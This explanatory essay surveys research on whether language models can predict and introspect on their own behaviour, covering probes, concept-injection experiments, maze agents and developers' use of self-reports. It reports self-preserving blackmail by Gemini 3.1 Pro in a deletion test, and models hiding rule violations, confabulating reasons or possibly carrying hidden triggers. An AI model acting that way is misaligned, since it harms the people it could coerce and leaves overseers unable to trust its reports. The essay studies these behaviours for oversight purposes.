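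One control would be to give the whole conversation to a different model and ask how the assistant would rate Putin. If its answers also depended on whether the assistant had a choice, we wouldn't need to suppose that GPT-4o had changed its mind. The study also measured only ratings later in the same conversation, not actions for or against Putin. Since the experiment involved no training, a new conversation would start without the essay.

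### Whether models act to fit their predictions

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, offers a general theory of such effects. It proposes that language models are best understood as predictors that try to keep their picture of the world accurate, and that they act by making some of their predictions come true. An action, on this view, is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the agent holds it, which makes it a kind of fixed point. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because a person who believes it will do it. A goal is a belief that the agent considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". The post says that the theory still lacks a full mathematical model. The theory also has trouble with distant goals, since a future Olympic champion may start training without expecting to win.

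The main example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that it often recognised a test as artificial and still misbehaved about a quarter of the time. It misbehaved more when it thought the test was a puzzle or a simulation than when it thought the test was a trap. In one case it reasoned that a scenario in which an AI was about to be deleted and had blackmail material was clearly a safety test, and that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The post argues that a model with stable preferences would vary less with the setting, whereas a predictor would continue whichever story seemed most coherent.

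The Gemini results also fit two plainer explanations. Many stories that contain a doomed AI and a compromising email end in blackmail, so a model that continues text in familiar ways will sometimes write that ending without predicting anything about itself. A model with a stable preference for giving users what they want would also behave differently in a puzzle and a trap, because users want different things in each.

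A language model trivially produces the words to which it assigns probability. After reinforcement learning, these probabilities no longer come only from predicting text, because the training has also made rewarded outputs more likely. The stronger claim is that a model has expectations about its own conduct and acts to fulfil them. If so, its forecasts should match its behaviour much better than they do. This mismatch may not refute the claim, since a model's stated forecasts could differ from the predictions that guide it, but then the stated forecasts can't count as evidence for the claim either.

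Blandfort and Pawar's training experiment is also weak evidence against the stronger claim. They taught four models to state their existing rates of answering yes. If the models acted to fit their self-descriptions, their behaviour should have stayed the same, because the descriptions already matched it, but all four changed. The evidence is weak because the models learned their rates imperfectly and fine-tuning can disturb behaviour in many ways.

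The analysis by Douglas and colleagues suggests a more modest version of the theory. A model trained only on other people's games may predict their moves well but still act on a mistaken forecast of its own play. Training on its own games brings its forecasts and its actual play closer together. Developers now train models heavily on the models' own outputs, which may push them in the direction the post describes.

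A better test would train a model on a description that differs from its current behaviour and measure whether its behaviour moves towards that description. Researchers could train one copy on documents that name the model and say it checks its work before reporting a task as finished, and another copy on the same documents with a different AI's name. They would then count how often each copy checks its work. If only the first copy checked more often than before, the description would have worked as a self-description. If both copies increased equally, they would just have learned how AI systems are supposed to behave.

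## Measurements inside models and the uses of self-reports

The evidence about language models so far has come from their words and choices. A model might also hold information about its future behaviour that never appears in its answers. Researchers can look for this information in open models, because they can record everything these models compute. As a model processes each piece of text, each of its layers (the successive stages of processing) produces a long list of numbers called activations.

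### Forecasting an answer before it is written

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used probes to forecast what Llama 3.1 8B would do before it wrote anything. They took the activations for the last token of the prompt from the 18th of the model's 32 layers. In the main test, the model explained its reasoning before answering a multiple-choice question, and they used the probe to forecast the answer.

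The probe's accuracy was 88% on one set of questions but much lower on others. Ashok and May therefore had it make a forecast only when its confidence passed a threshold, which they set so that about 90% of its forecasts should be right. The probe then made forecasts about whether the model would refuse a request for 83% of a set of harmful and harmless prompts. It made forecasts about whether the model would decline a question as unanswerable for 44% of one set and 15% of another. More than 90% of its forecasts were right on each of these three sets. But when the task was to forecast whether the model would be confident in its answer, the probe made a forecast for only about 4% of prompts.

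The probes did worse when the model wrote longer answers, and they failed to predict whether an answer would be wrong. The second failure isn't surprising, because if the activations clearly showed that an answer was wrong, the model could probably have given a better one.

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, had more success detecting errors by reading a model's activations while it answered. Their system, Gnosis, is a small network that reads both these activations and attention, which is how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text. The table shows how well Gnosis separated right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

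| Model answering | Competition maths | Trivia | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Gnosis came close to its best accuracy once 40% of an answer had been generated, so it could be used to stop failing attempts early. But this is closer to grading a partial answer than to predicting the result before the answer begins.

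The results also don't show that a model's activations always hold information an outsider lacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read only the text, judged gpt-oss-20b's maths answers better than Gnosis did (0.92 compared with 0.85), though it did worse on the Qwen models' maths. A version of Gnosis trained on the smallest Qwen model scored 0.93 on the 4B Thinking model's maths answers, almost as high as the version trained on the 4B Thinking model itself, so the signs of a coming error seem to be similar across a family of models.

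### Why a readable signal is not self-knowledge

In both papers, a separate classifier makes the prediction, although the titles describe models predicting themselves. A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model can use that information when someone asks about it.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a model's self-reports with measurements inside it. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish copies from every stage of its training. The model read nine short numbered sentences, and the researchers disturbed its processing of one by adding the same vector (a list of numbers) to the activations for each word, without changing the text. They then asked the model which sentence they had targeted and trained a probe to identify it.

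Early in training, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. By the end of basic training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. So for much of its training, the model contained information that it couldn't report.

But the probe also did better than chance on an untrained network with random weights, finding the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. A random network has no self-knowledge, and the disturbance leaves traces because later computations depend on earlier ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes the general point with sentiment analysis, where a model uses its activations to classify a film review as positive, but nobody would call that introspection.

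A poor report also doesn't show that a model is generally unable to report such things. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed the finished model at a slightly later layer, it found the sentence only 37.7% of the time.

### Planting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran the best-known experiments on whether a model's reports depend on its internal states, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To plant the concept of bread in a Claude model, he asked the model to tell him about bread, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a vector that roughly represents "bread".

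In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the bread vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.

The model succeeded if it said that it detected a thought and named the right concept. It had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the thought from what it had already written. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials.

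In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect an injected thought. Their correct detections would mean little if such false alarms were common. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, 100 trials would pass without one only about one time in twenty.

An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the models didn't say yes more often. Or the injection might make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and saying "yes, I detect a thought" might be the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey tested this with a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of the injections.

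Another experiment tested what a model reports about its own intentions. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that word. Normally the model called it an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations from before the word, Opus 4.1 more often said that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason. Its report therefore depended partly on its earlier activations but was still false.

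### Replications and objections

*Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The table gives each model's results at the layer where it did best on that measure, counting only coherent replies.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
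| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models detected an injected concept far more often than they correctly identified it. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" three quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without detecting its content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own choices.

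Their other controls were less reassuring than Lindsey's. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, in 29% of coherent replies it said it could feel that it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Suggestibility could explain a good part of the effect, but not all of it, because Qwen claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims.

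Some models may detect injections that they don't report. When Qwen and Llama denied noticing an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) attributes part of this underreporting to the training that teaches models to refuse requests. Removing the direction associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B's activations raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Training a model to deny having inner states could therefore suppress accurate reports, though it also seems to prevent some false ones.

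The main objection to Lindsey's design is that a model could succeed just by noticing that something was odd, since every injected trial was also an unusual one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* added trials that left the activations alone and instead stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these as injected thoughts too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

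*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an oddity can be introspection, as long as the oddity arose inside the model, the report depends on it, and the report doesn't just put the injected state into words. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. A smoke alarm that also responds to steam still detects something, but its alarm is not reliable evidence of fire.

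Researchers may also need a better control for the disturbance itself. They usually compare a concept vector with a random vector of the same size, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two vectors of equal size can do very different amounts of damage to a model's processing. If the concept vector does more damage, the model may be detecting that damage rather than the concept.

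### A present state and a future choice

A model that detected injected thoughts perfectly could still be bad at predicting its own actions. Marta can notice at the lift doors that her legs ache, but that doesn't tell her how often she will take the stairs next month. Similarly, Lindsey reserves "introspection" for access to present internal states and prefers "self-modelling" for knowledge of what one would do in a described situation.

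An injected thought is present in the activations while the model answers the question about it, but Blandfort and Pawar suggested that no single computation contains the rate of a behaviour across many situations.

A probe could still help to estimate such a rate. If it can predict whether a model will refuse a given request, researchers can run it on thousands of requests and average the predictions. However, they would need realistic requests from the situation they care about, and a record of the model's behaviour to train the probe on. This method would take less compute than measuring the behaviour directly, and it would not use the model's self-reports.

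### Knowing about a wall and walking into it

An agent can also have the right information about its situation and still act badly. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b in a simple maze drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, it saw the whole maze, reasoned in writing, and moved one cell up, down, left or right.

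Before the model began to reason, probes of its activations detected whether it had the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy in situations they weren't trained on. They located the model within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. The model's moves were less reliable. In three cases the researchers describe, the model chose to walk into a wall, even though it correctly answered in a separate query that the wall blocked the way.

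The belief-action gap measures how much an agent loses by not choosing the best move given its own information:

gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move it made).

Suppose the activations suggest an 80% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 20% chance that it is in cell B. Going up is worth 10 in A and nothing in B, while going down is worth 4 in A and 8 in B. The expected value is then 8 for going up and 4.8 for going down, so choosing to go down loses 3.2 in expected value. The researchers calculate the loss caused by uncertainty about the cell separately.

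The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. The model seems to have used the information it had more consistently. A clearer representation of its location doesn't explain its better choices, because the probes became less accurate after reasoning.

The size of the gap is uncertain, though. Okcu and colleagues had to infer from the model's moves how much it valued each position. Their estimates predicted only 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, while guessing among the four directions would get 25% right. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from poor estimates. The wall cases don't depend on these estimates, but there are only three of them. The study also covers only one model in one maze.

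The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. On average, it gave the move it eventually made a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, often hundreds of words before it announced a decision. A model asked to predict its move before reasoning may therefore not have decided yet, and by halfway through it may have decided without saying so.

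When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where it had been less than 70% sure, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. But adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random vector. The researchers could still predict quite well how decided the model was from activations at the same place, so a measurement that predicts a decision may be no use for changing it.

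### How developers use self-reports

Models' forecasts of their own actions mostly describe AI assistants in general and flatter the model being asked. Developers still ask models about themselves, partly to find out whether a model has the values they tried to give it. Anthropic, however, trains Claude on a constitution, a long document describing the character and values the company wants it to have, so Claude can state those values whether or not they affect what it does. Similarly, Lindsey points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the usual design for language models) because training taught it to, without examining itself.

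A developer could ask the model the same question about AI assistants in general, to see whether its answer about itself contains anything specific to it. The developer would also need a record of how the model acts when following a stated value has a downside for it, such as having to admit a mistake that the user hadn't noticed. If the model says it values honesty but hides the mistake, the developer should rely on the record rather than on what the model says about itself.

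Developers also interview models about their preferences and welfare. In 2025 Anthropic committed to interviewing models when it retires them and recording any preferences they express about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. Its system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4 includes a welfare assessment that used interviews and tests of which tasks the model chose.

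An interviewer asking a model about its welfare should first repeat the question in many new conversations, sometimes hinting at contentment and sometimes at distress. If the answers follow the hints, they are weak evidence about the model. Consistent answers aren't enough either, because training can make a model repeat one answer every time. Choices between tasks are harder to learn by rote, and measurements inside the model may show whether a report changes when the state it describes changes. But there is no recognised measure of welfare inside a model, so researchers can't yet check an interview about suffering with the kind of test that Lindsey used for "bread".

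A third use is to ask a model after a task whether it broke any rules. In 2025, OpenAI described a method in which a model writes a separate "confession" after its answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. Developers can check the confession against a record of what the model did, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. They need to count both the false confessions and the violations the model left out.

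A confession can be much more informative than a denial. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, confesses in 60% of those cases, and wrongly confesses in 2% of the others. In 1,000 tasks, it makes 60 true confessions and 18 false ones, so a confession is right 77% of the time. It denies breaking the rule in the other 922 tasks, and 40 of those denials are false. An investigator who starts with the confessions will quickly find 60 of the 100 violations, but will have to check the denials to find the other 40.

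Before releasing a model, a developer might also ask the model how often it would misbehave in situations that nobody has tested. The developer should also get a forecast from a second model or a person, given the same description and the same past results, and publish both forecasts next to the measured rate. If the outside forecast is as accurate as the model's own, there is no reason to ask the model. Developers should repeat the comparison after any further training.

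The best reason to keep using self-reports is that they can suggest what to investigate. Asking a model whether it has a hidden trigger takes seconds, and Betley and colleagues found that the answer can be somewhat informative. Following up on an answer could reveal something that ordinary tests would have missed, though it may waste an hour if the answer is wrong. Self-reports may also become more accurate, since the experiments on refusal suggest that some models already detect more than they report.

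Critics can reply that a reassuring report does more harm than a false alarm, because people may stop looking for problems. Lindsey also warns that a model with better access to its own states might become better at deceiving people. A more ordinary danger is that developers will reward the reports they hope to hear. A model rewarded for saying it would never cheat will say so more often, even if it cheats as much as before. Developers who want to use self-reports as evidence should therefore keep some questions out of training and reward accuracy only where they can check it.
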